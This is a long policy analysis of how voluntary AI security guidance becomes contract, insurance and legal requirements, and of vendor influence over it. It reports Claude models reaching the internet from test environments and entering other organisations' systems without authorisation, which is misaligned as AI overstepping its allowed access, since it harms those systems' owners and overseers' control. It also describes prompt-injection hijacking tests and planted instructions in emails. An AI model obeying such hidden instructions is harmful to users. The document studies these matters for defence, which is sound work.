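NIST's most detailed planned guidance on AI security is a set of control overlays based on Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. An overlay selects the controls that matter in a particular setting and explains how to apply them there. For example, an overlay might turn a general control on limiting access into a rule about which company databases an AI agent may read.

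According to NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST published a concept paper on 14 August 2025, when the project was called COSAiS. The paper proposed five overlays, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. In January 2026, NIST released an annotated outline of the overlay on predictive AI, meaning models that make forecasts or classifications, and took feedback until 13 February. On 20 October, it renamed the project COSIS because an executive order had directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The outline was still the latest draft on the page.

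After more than a year, NIST had outlined one of the five overlays, and it was not one of the two on agents. The slow pace gives critics a chance to object, but companies are already using agents and need a list of controls to check them against. Until NIST finishes, many will probably use a vendor's list, and they may want NIST's version to match what they have already bought.

NIST invites anyone to join a Slack channel to discuss the overlays with its lead researchers, give feedback in real time and "contribute to overlay development". This is easier for a small company or a student than writing a formal comment. It also suits vendors, who can pay someone to follow the discussion every day. A formal comment leaves a public record with a name on it, but it would be much harder for a reader of a finished overlay to learn that a control began as a vendor's Slack message, unless NIST tracked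 such suggestions and published them.

The sources listed for the overlays are all NIST documents: the catalogue of controls, a guide to developing generative AI securely, a draft on managing the misuse of AI models, and AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks. The project's publications page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), lists only the taxonomy as directly related. Two of the taxonomy's authors worked for Cisco.

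### Company employees as authors

*Adversarial Machine Learning* is a taxonomy that sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and describes ways to mitigate them. The 2023 edition had four authors. Apostol Vassilev worked at NIST, Alina Oprea at Northeastern University, and Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson at Robust Intelligence, a start-up that sold tests and filters for AI models.

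Cisco then bought Robust Intelligence. The next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists Fordyce and Anderson as Cisco employees, alongside four authors from NIST, Northeastern, the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's earlier name) and its British counterpart. A week after publication, NIST uploaded a corrected version in which the authors' affiliations reflected "recent corporate acquisitions". Anderson and Fordyce presented the taxonomy on Cisco's security blog and described Cisco as a company that helps create shared standards.

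A new edition is open for comment, including from vendors, until 18 December 2026. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), has five authors, none from Cisco. Anderson is no longer an author, and Fordyce has moved to ElevenLabs, an AI voice company. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and draws on a literature review, conversations with experts and research by NIST specialists.

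There is no evidence that the company authors slanted the taxonomy. They were a minority in 2025, when they shared the work with two government institutes and a university professor. NIST printed their employers' names on the title page, which is more disclosure than readers get for suggestions made on Slack.

But authors decide which attacks get a category, and authors who build filters may favour attacks that filters can catch. The overlays draw on the taxonomy, so an attack missing from it may be less likely to get a control. NIST could check for such omissions by asking people with no product to sell to list attacks independently and comparing their list with the taxonomy.

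### ATLAS and the footnotes

MITRE's ATLAS, which many security teams treat as a neutral reference, also began partly as the work of companies. Microsoft and MITRE released it in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with contributions from IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch and others. Its format came from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of methods hackers use against ordinary computer systems. MITRE later renamed the matrix ATLAS and has maintained it since.

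The companies had good reasons to take part, because they ran some of the largest machine learning systems and had seen attacks on them. The matrix's origin matters mainly for counting sources, because ATLAS and Microsoft's own taxonomy are not fully independent lists of threats.

MITRE's *SAFE-AI* recommends controls from NIST's 800-53 catalogue to defend AI systems against threats that companies helped to list. It also discusses the risk that remains after a company applies the controls. The controls have been used for longer in ordinary computing, but that experience can't show how well they work against prompt injection.

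Vendors' reports can also reach NIST through citations in comments from organizations that have nothing to sell. *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, cites a blog post in which the security company Koi reported finding 341 malicious add-ons for agents. The Frontier Model Forum's comment links to blog posts by Meta and Microsoft. Readers can follow these citations to the vendors, but if NIST later cited the think tank for the number of malicious add-ons, readers would have to check the think tank's comment to learn that the number came from Koi.

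All seven footnotes in NIST's January 2026 request cite NIST's own work, but Cisco employees helped write one of the cited works, the 2025 taxonomy. A reader would have to open the taxonomy to find this out.

### From a workshop to new guidance

Workshops leave less of a record than formal comments, but they can influence what NIST does next. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a 14 May meeting where more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere discussed incidents involving AI. NIST writes that the findings will help shape its future work, including an update to its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

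In their comments in March, Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that the government's definitions of an incident don't fit an agent that causes harm while acting within its permissions. By October, the government had a definition that covers some of these cases. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's policies or safeguards. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's permissions, and it excludes actions directed by an attacker.

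The timing alone can't establish that the agencies acted because the companies asked them to. The agencies could have noticed the gap themselves, and closing it doesn't obviously help the companies, because a clear definition makes it easier to ask an AI developer how many control incidents it has had. The ten voluntary practices also include notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The industry request may therefore have led to better evidence.

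### NIST's own experiments

NIST can run its own tests instead of relying on what companies tell it. In January 2025 its staff tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses prompt injection to take control of an agent. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how they used AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks and attacks, to test an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The most effective existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks aimed at the agent, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time.

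Both tests used the same model, so the 11% success rate reflected the weakness of the attacks as much as the strength of the agent. A company that ran only the first test could truthfully have advertised that its agent resisted 89% of the best known attack's attempts, even though a more determined attacker would have succeeded about four times in five. The exact figures come from an old model and will not apply to current agents, but the problem with testing only against known attacks remains.

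NIST later argued that security tests must keep changing as attackers do, and described competitions in which people try to break real models and their defences. It also reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones, and that testers had tricked them into sending phishing emails and running malware. NIST sells no products, but as a US agency it is not a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor. As with vendors' work, its comparison is more convincing if outsiders can repeat it.

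These experiments are much better evidence than a count of comments, though they measure the danger more than the remedies. The same method could test some of what commenters asked for. NIST could run its best attack against an agent with full access to a user's account, then against the same agent with its own narrow credentials, and compare how often the attacker gets the data. The test wouldn't show how many real attacks the credentials would prevent, but it would take weeks instead of years, and NIST could use it to judge whether a control is worth recommending before writing the guideline.

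Vendors can also draw conclusions from NIST's measurements that the measurements don't support. In an article about agent security, AI CERTs, which promotes professional certifications, correctly reports the rise from 11% to 81%. It then concludes from this and other laboratory results that agents' workflows are "actively under assault", although the testers themselves carried out the attacks in NIST's trials.

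## How voluntary guidance becomes a purchasing or legal requirement

NIST and OWASP cannot make private companies follow their guidelines. Such guidance becomes binding when someone with money or legal authority refers to it. A buyer can write it into a contract, a customer can turn it into a questionnaire, an insurer can make it a condition of cover, and a court can treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. All four find it easier to use a checklist of what a company has done than a measurement of how well it resists attacks.

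### Contracts, questionnaires, insurers and courts

A document that goes into a contract needs a fixed version and requirements that a supplier can clearly breach. "The supplier must keep a list of every tool its agents can use" is easy to enforce. "Fewer than one in five prompt injections may succeed" is closer to what the buyer wants, but the two sides would have to agree on who attacks and how hard they try. In NIST's hijacking tests, the strongest previously known attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%, so whether the agent met this term would have depended on which attack was used.

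Buyers need questionnaire answers they can compare quickly. A bank that sends 80 questions to 500 suppliers gets 40,000 answers, and its staff will only get through them if most are yes or no. Suppliers also prefer answers they can reuse for other customers. "Do you test for prompt injection?" suits both sides, but a company that spent an afternoon on known attacks and one that hired red-teamers for a year would both answer yes. The answers become binding if the buyer attaches them to the contract.

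Insurers ask similar questions before they sell a policy, and a customer that answers wrongly can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of a US manufacturer, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Travelers alleged that the company used it only to protect its firewall, and the company agreed to give up the policy. The dispute was about whether the control was in place as described, and Travelers did not have to prove that the control would have stopped the attack.

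Insurance for AI is less settled. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026, so some customers may be unable to get cover whatever controls they have. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company instead links insurance for AI agents to its own standard, AIUC-1. Unlike other users of checklists, insurers see both a customer's answers and its later claims. With enough claims, they could work out which controls go with smaller losses, though companies with those controls may also differ in other ways.

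Courts look at what a company did before the harm occurred. In the best-known American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a safeguard. Common practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the matter, and the same would presumably apply to a NIST guideline on agents. A guideline with numbered controls would still be useful to both sides, because a lawyer can go through them one by one.

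Some US states name voluntary frameworks in their laws. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a listed framework, such as NIST's 800-53 catalogue. Texas's AI law of 2025 protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Neither law requires the company to show that following the framework reduced harm.

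### What the White House requires of federal buyers

Federal agencies buy so much that their contract terms can become common in other contracts. On 3 April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI, M-25-21 and M-25-22. Neither names a NIST framework, OWASP, MITRE or any company's framework.

M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), gave agencies a year to document minimum safeguards for the "high-impact" AI they use, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. If the agency cannot see the model's code or data, it can query the service and study the outputs. An independent reviewer from the same agency must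 examine the impact assessment. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, but must report the waiver to OMB.

OMB memorandum M-25-21 devotes little space to security. It requires monitoring to cover "performance and security" and lists deliberate manipulation of a model last among seven sources of risk. An agency could follow the memorandum carefully without ever testing a model for prompt injection.

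OMB's M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), sets the rules for agencies buying AI. It applies to solicitations issued from about the end of September 2025 and excludes AI in national security systems and in common commercial products such as word processors. Contracts must cover data ownership, privacy and protection against vendor lock-in, and must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. For its own evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined. That data should be as close as possible to what the system will process in use, and the vendor should not have access to it.

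This rule comes closer to measuring an outcome than any of the frameworks do. Because the vendor cannot see the test data, it cannot train its product to pass. An agency could test for prompt injection by hiding a few malicious instructions among ordinary documents and seeing whether the product follows them, which it could not learn from a questionnaire. Such tests would let buyers find out what works in Grigg's market for silver bullets, where even sellers don't know.

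The rule has two weaknesses. First, OMB lets agencies leave the testing to the vendor "when most appropriate", as long as they monitor it closely and get results detailed enough for someone else to verify, if practicable. Second, the stated aim of independent evaluation is to check that a system is fit for purpose, which an agency may read as accuracy alone. A small agency with no one who can write an attack will probably read it that way.

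NIST's guidance still reaches these contracts indirectly. OMB requires AI systems that operate as federal information systems to get an authorisation to operate under Circular A-130, its general policy on managing information. That policy directs agencies to NIST's security standards, including the 800-53 catalogue. The catalogue's controls are for information systems in general, and NIST has not yet finished the AI overlays that would adapt them to agents.

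### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that other agencies use to buy. In 2026 it wrote a standard clause for AI, and the clause's references to NIST changed with each version.

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and would have required contractors to provide, on request, "System documentation consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines". NIST published that framework in 2023 as a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The draft named no industry framework and did not mention prompt injection.

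A contractor could have met the requirement in GSA's draft with existing commercial documents, such as a system card (a developer's published description of a model and its tests), so the wording made NIST's framework a standard for paperwork. Another term, which didn't depend on the framework, would have let GSA run its own automated benchmarks on the system at any time without showing the contractor the data or methods. Those benchmarks could have produced real evidence about the product.

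The draft also used the federal definition of a security incident, which Anthropic and Microsoft objected to in their comments to NIST. A contractor had to report an incident within 72 hours, but harm done by an agent acting within its permissions might not have counted as one.

In the June draft, GSA used NIST's framework for a different purpose, to define the roles its requirements would have covered. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that these were developers, operators, integrators and service providers throughout the supply chain. GSA's definitions referred to Appendix A of the framework, which describes who does what in building and running an AI system.

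The final clause took effect on 19 October. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA removed the role definitions. The clause now covers any subcontractor whose work with government data counts as "AI design, AI development, AI deployment, or operation and monitoring tasks". These are the names of task groups in NIST's Appendix A, so the clause appears to still use some of the appendix's vocabulary. The clause also refers to "NIST SP 800-53, Rev. 5", the current edition of the control catalogue, but only to help define open-source components, and this reference does not require contractors to adopt the catalogue's controls.

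Companies influenced the clause more visibly than frameworks did. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles", which required models to avoid ideological judgements. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final text eased the rules on foreign control for fully open models and dropped most of the language on bias. GSA also set a limit of 25% of the affected order's value on what a contractor owes for decommissioning a system after a termination for cause.

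It is harder to show which comment caused which change. A GSA spokesperson said the revised clause reflects the agency's engagement with stakeholders, so the comments evidently had some effect. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had written that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA then limited the obligations to subcontractors that handle government data. The match is close, but other commenters may have asked for the same thing. Will says only that a new definition "resembles" one proposed by Jessica Tillipman, a law professor at George Washington University. A line-by-line comparison of the versions would make such changes easier to trace, but GSA does not expect to publish one.

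Contractors will show compliance mainly through documents. According to Wiley, the evidence consists of terms passed down to subcontractors, statements signed by those subcontractors, and records of the contractor's own checks. GSA kept its right to run automated assessments of a model's safety and truthfulness, but these take more work than filing a signed statement because someone has to design, run and interpret them.

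Vendors also have good reason to want notice of the tests, because they could lose a contract over the results. ACT (2026), the association of small developers, asked GSA to disclose a fixed, high-level description of the bias benchmarks at the start of a contract. For security tests, a description that revealed the attacks would let vendors prepare for those attacks alone. GSA could describe what it will test, such as resistance to hidden instructions in documents, and keep the instructions themselves secret. ACT also asked for a risk-based standard modelled on NIST's 2018 framework for ordinary information systems, not on the AI framework in GSA's drafts.

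### The 2026 defence authorisation act

Congress referred to NIST more directly in the annual defence law enacted on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires. "To the maximum extent feasible", the framework must "draw on existing cybersecurity reference documents, including the NIST Special Publication 800 series". It must also extend the department's existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect sensitive information.

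Section 1513 doesn't name OWASP, ATLAS or a vendor's framework. Nor does it name NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which both fall outside the 800 series. The 800-53 catalogue is in the series, so the AI overlays may eventually reach defence contractors through Section 1513. If they do, a suggestion that a vendor made in NIST's Slack channel could become a condition of selling AI to the Pentagon. There is no evidence yet that anything has become a requirement this way.

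The law requires the department to make the framework binding by amending its purchasing regulations, or doing something similar, so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host its AI must follow the framework's practices. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that this would add the requirements to both the regulations and the certification programme. Congress required a progress report within 180 days but set no date for finishing the framework.

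The Secretary "shall seek to collaborate with industry and academia" on the framework, which must include an evaluation of commercial platforms for monitoring AI systems. Some vendors may therefore help write requirements in a document that also assesses their products. Congress balanced this somewhat by requiring the department to weigh costs against benefits and to include measures of "progress and effectiveness". The department can easily measure progress, for example by counting the contractors that have adopted a control. To measure effectiveness, it would have to check whether those contractors lose fewer models or less data than others, and the law does not explain how.

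U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) covers the Defense Department's own practices. It calls for an AI security policy within 180 days and a report by 31 August 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* says the required review includes commercial products that protect AI while it runs and "alignment with industry frameworks". Section 1512 therefore gives vendor frameworks a chance of adoption that section 1513 does not, although the review could find them unsuitable.

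The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation takes some credit for the AI security procurement provision, writing in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it "directly advocated" for it. This documents the group's lobbying, but doesn't show that Congress would have left the provision out otherwise.

### Three questions from a university questionnaire

Universities publish their questionnaires for vendors, which private buyers rarely do. EDUCAUSE, an American association for university technology staff, offers the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit for free, and version 4 added questions on AI. Three of these questions can be traced to quite different kinds of evidence.

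One question is whether the supplier's policies for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks are clearly posted and effective. A supplier can answer yes by posting a policy. The question was very likely copied from the "Govern" part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, because it matches a sentence there almost phrase by phrase. NIST developed the framework through workshops, drafts and public comments, and the sentence reflects a consensus about good management, with no experiment behind it.

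Another question is whether the supplier limits the model's privileges by default. OWASP gave this advice in its 2023 entry on prompt injection, and NIST's 800-53 catalogue has a general control called "least privilege". Long before either, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers that every program should have only the access it needs. They drew on experience with shared computers and did not measure breaches. The question's wording could have come from OWASP, NIST or ordinary security training.

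Another question in the toolkit is whether the supplier limits the computing resources a model can use per request, step and action. This closely resembles OWASP's 2023 entry on denial of service, which recommended a cap "per request or step". The next link is documented, because OWASP's entry cites *Sponge Examples*, a 2020 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They designed inputs that made language and vision models use 10 to 200 times as much energy as normal, and proposed cutting off any input that exceeds a set limit. Of the three questions, this one has the best evidence, and it is easy to see why a cap should work.

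None of the three questions traces back to a vendor's report, which counts against the idea that buyers' questionnaires are mostly marketing. But three is a small sample, and all three questions concern risks known before agents became common. Questions about newer risks, such as tool poisoning, would be more likely to trace back to a vendor, since a vendor first described that attack.

A university that receives three "yes" answers cannot see these differences. It gives the posted policy, an untested management practice, the same tick as the resource limit, which blocks an attack that researchers have demonstrated.

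### Europe's harmonised standards

In Europe, a standard can have legal force while remaining voluntary. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to resist attacks including data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It leaves the technical detail to standards, which the European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write. The Commission can then cite a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

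A company may prove compliance without following the standard, but this usually costs more and is less certain. The difference is largest for some biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, which a company can assess itself only if it fully applies the harmonised standards. Otherwise, it has to bring in an outside body. Few companies would choose to do without the standard, so the people who write it largely decide what the law means in practice.

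A joint committee called JTC 21 writes the standards. In *Bias Baked In*, published in January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, found that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, including Microsoft and IBM, while 9% came from civil society. The group argued that the AI industry was helping to set its own rules.

The committee's voting rules partly address this. Experts write and discuss the drafts, but national standards bodies cast the formal votes, so the four Microsoft employees do not each have a vote. EU law also gives organisations representing consumers, workers and small businesses the right to take part, but not to vote. As with OWASP, companies employ many of the people who understand the technology.

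The count still matters, because most of a standard's content is settled before the vote. If a national body objects to three of a draft's 200 requirements, the other 197 go through as the experts wrote them. A large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years, which a consumer group with one technology specialist can't match. Corporate Europe Observatory's figures show who was in a position to influence the text, but establishing that anyone weakened it would require comparing successive drafts with members' comments.

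The standards are late, and the one on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, was still a draft at the end of 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up the work by letting small groups of experts finish the most delayed texts and allowing publication without a final vote if a draft passed its public enquiry. Skipping the vote saves months but removes a late chance to catch mistakes. Even after publication, a standard does not create the presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

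Partly because of these delays, the EU postponed the rules themselves. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Companies preparing before then have to work from drafts, or from frameworks such as Cisco's, which Cisco itself matched to Article 15. That match has no legal effect, so a company that followed Cisco's framework in full would still have to prove that it complies with the Act.

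### From a British code to a European standard

The UK offers the clearest documented case of voluntary guidance becoming a standard, because the government announced its plan in advance and readers don't have to infer the connection from similar wording. In January 2025 the government published a Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI with 13 principles and said it would take the code to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI issued a technical specification with the same 13 principles that April, and had turned it into a full European Standard, EN 304 223, by January 2026.

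Companies contributed to the code at several points. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reviewed security recommendations as part of research the government commissioned before drafting the code. John Sotiropoulos of Kainos, who also worked on OWASP's LLM list, wrote the guide to implementing it. Both contributions are public, but it is unclear whether any particular principle came from Mindgard, because much of the same advice was already in guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its foreign partners published in 2023.

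The code's principles mostly describe what organisations should do, such as tracking their assets and testing their systems, and set no pass mark for the tests. This makes them easy to apply to many kinds of AI and to turn into questions for a supplier. A company that tested its model and recorded that most attacks succeeded would have done the testing, though it would then have to deal with the result under other principles.

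EN 304 223 does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, to write the standards that do. But national standards bodies across Europe must adopt a European Standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. A buyer who wants suppliers to follow the British code can now cite the standard's number in the contract instead of explaining the code.

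## How certification and audit turn frameworks into proof of compliance

A buyer who cites a standard in a contract still has to find out whether the supplier follows it. Few buyers can inspect a supplier's systems themselves, so most accept a certificate or a report from an outside firm. AI certification and auditing are still new, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes current practice as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

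### An engagement step by step

Suppose a start-up sells an AI agent that handles refunds for online shops, and a large retailer asks for proof that the agent is secure. The start-up chooses and pays an audit firm, although the retailer will rely on the result.

The start-up and the auditor then agree on the criteria the auditor will judge it against. In a SOC 2 examination, a common security report in the US, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) sets broad criteria, but the start-up writes the specific controls it claims to have. The start-up also sets the scope, so it could include its customer database and staff laptops but leave out the language model it rents from another company.

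Next, the auditor reads policies, interviews staff and checks a sample of records. Suppose one control requires an employee to review every change to the agent's tools. The start-up made 1,000 changes last year and skipped the review for 50 of them. If the auditor checks 25 changes at random, there is about a 27% chance of finding no skipped reviews. A larger sample would probably catch a lapse this common. Sampling works much worse against an attacker, who needs only one bad change. If exactly one of the 1,000 changes was malicious, a sample of 25 would include it 2.5% of the time.

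The final report describes the system, lists any failures the auditor found, and gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were well designed. The fuller version also gives an opinion on whether they worked over a stated period. Many readers see only part of this. According to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, most people who evaluate AI systems present their results to customers in something like a summary SOC report. The retailer's purchasing staff may see only a badge on the start-up's website and conclude that the agent is secure, even though the auditor's opinion was about a list of controls and may not have covered the model.

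### Auditing a process and attacking a system

Researchers distinguish between process audits, which examine how a company governs its AI, and technology-oriented audits, which examine what the AI system does. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue that an assessment needs both.

At the refund start-up, a process auditor would ask who is responsible for security, whether the company tests for prompt injection, and what it does with the results. A technical tester would hide instructions in a customer's email and measure how often the agent sends money to the wrong account. In NIST's hijacking tests, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 11% to 81% when the testers wrote new attacks. A process auditor could have approved the company's testing at either rate, because the company had a test and kept a record of it.

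A technical test covers only one version of an agent in one period. If a company switches to a new model a week later, the result may no longer apply, and only a review of the company's processes can show whether it will test again. But process audits are also easier to sell in large numbers, because an auditor can ask a bank and a games company much the same questions.

### ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Controls Matrix and AIUC-1

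Three schemes for AI differ mainly in how much they depend on testing.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Controls Matrix and STAR registry | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | International committee of experts sent by national standards bodies | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up |
| Who earns money | ISO sells the text and certifiers sell audits | The text is free; the Alliance sells membership, training and certification | The start-up sells certification and arranges insurance |
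| Requirements | Rules for managing AI, plus 38 controls to consider | 243 control objectives in 18 areas | About 50 requirements in six areas |
| Technical testing | The auditor does not have to attack the system | None for a self-assessment | Tests of the agent, repeated every quarter |
| Outcome data | None known | None known | None known |

ISO/IEC 42001 covers a management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI. The organisation assesses its own risks, chooses controls and explains any it leaves out. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter annual audits in between. People have misunderstood the standard since it appeared in 2023. Z/Yen's *Patrick Sullivan On The Certifier’s View Of AI Standards And Regulation*, a podcast with an executive of the audit firm A-LIGN, covers early confusion between ISO/IEC 42001 and AI security standards,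 and later misunderstandings about its link to the EU's AI Act.

Microsoft, Oracle and Anthropic all have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic has since reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. The certificate still has value, and good management may even be why Anthropic found and reported the cases. But the certificate doesn't guarantee that models will stay inside their test environments.

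The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix goes into more detail on security. A company can answer a questionnaire based on it and post the answers in STAR, the Alliance's public registry. At the first level, the company assesses itself, and the Alliance offers a service that uses a language model to grade the answers. The second level requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as well. Neither level requires an outsider to test the product by attacking it. Because the answers are public, a customer, a rival or a former employee can spot a false one.

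AIUC-1 comes closest to measuring resistance to attack. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that the AICPA and the start-up behind AIUC-1 now jointly offer a combined SOC 2 examination and AIUC-1 certification, with quarterly technical tests of agents. Because agents and attacks change quickly, retesting is valuable as long as the testers also write new attacks. An insurer that covers certified agents could compare their test scores with later claims, which would supply the outcome data that all three schemes appear to lack.

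### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The largest trial of AI assurance so far is about to begin. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models are to set up four layers of oversight, which Mascellino describes:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems
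- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent "external auditor or evaluator" who checks the same thing from outside
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) points out that the accord names no auditors. Illinois, by contrast, requires an audit by law, but Bramwell objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) that the profession the statute describes doesn't exist yet.

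In early December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee. No deadline applies to the auditors' work.

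Oddly, each company is to hire its auditor at least a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor will presumably use. An auditor hired early might usefully point out gaps in a draft, but one that helps write the standards will later be judging its own work. The standards are also internal, so six companies could adopt six different minimums, and an auditor could truthfully report that each had met its own. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards and best practices, which could narrow the differences.

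The accord is more ambitious than ISO/IEC 42001 in one respect, because the outside auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls work, which should mean testing them. But what counts as working is still undecided, and the result will depend on which attacks the auditor tries.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also loose. The Frontier Model Forum, which several of the signatories belong to, counts as third-party assessment some work that mainly gives a developer extra expertise or staff during busy periods of testing. Such work may well make a model safer, but it doesn't check the developer's claims, so a company that relied on it to meet the accord would have an outside evaluator but no independent check.

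The public may not learn much from the audits either. The outside auditor reports to the board committee, and the published deadlines include no date for releasing anything. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, warns that nondisclosure agreements can limit what outside red-teamers tell the public. Without at least a published summary of the scope and the failures, customers will know only that an audit took place, and will have little more to go on than the companies' own safety reports.

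### What the auditors ask for

In November 2026, executives of two audit firms asked for rules on auditors. Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, wrote that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In her example, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers may take as an endorsement of the whole system. The evaluator may also have helped to design the controls it reviewed. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, openness about methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the quality of the work.

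Three days later, Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN made a similar appeal in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). He argues that a credible market would also protect auditors who do the work properly from "being undercut by those who don't".

Both firms would probably gain from such rules. A note above Desai's article discloses that Schellman sells the kind of accredited assurance she discusses. Schellman has already certified one of the six signatories, Anthropic, to ISO/IEC 42001. A-LIGN sells red-teaming and audits for ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2. Sullivan, who works there, is asking for rules about who may carry out such audits and also helps to define what an AI auditor should know. He sits on an ISO committee, and A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025) credits him with leading the group that wrote a "body of knowledge"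 for AI auditors.

One evaluator might charge $2 million to attack a model for three months, while another charges $200,000 for two weeks of interviews. A developer could hire either and say it had hired an external auditor. If customers can't tell the two apart, the cheaper firm will win most of the work, much as bad cars push good ones out of the market in Akerlof's market for lemons. Rules on scope and disclosure would help customers see the difference.

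Rules on qualifications are harder to judge. Requiring accreditation would favour firms that already have it and might exclude small research groups that are better at finding out how a model misbehaves. Desai partly accepts this, writing that technical evaluators understand attacks, assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. She also warns against making assurance too expensive for small developers.

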